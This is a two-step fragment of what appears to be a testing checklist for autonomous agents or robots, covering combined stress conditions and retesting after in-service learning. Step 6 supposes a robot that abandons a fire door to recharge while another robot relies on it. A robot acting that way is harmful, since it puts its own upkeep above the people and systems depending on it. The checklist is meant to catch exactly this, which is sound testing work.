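6. **Combinations.** Abort an option while the battery is low and another robot is relying on it. A robot that leaves the fire door to go and recharge will pass every test up to this one.
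7. **Further training.** If the agent will learn in service, let it train for as long as it would between two scheduled checks, freeze it and repeat steps 2 to 6. If it now fails a test that it passed before, the interval between checks is too long or the training needs tighter limits.
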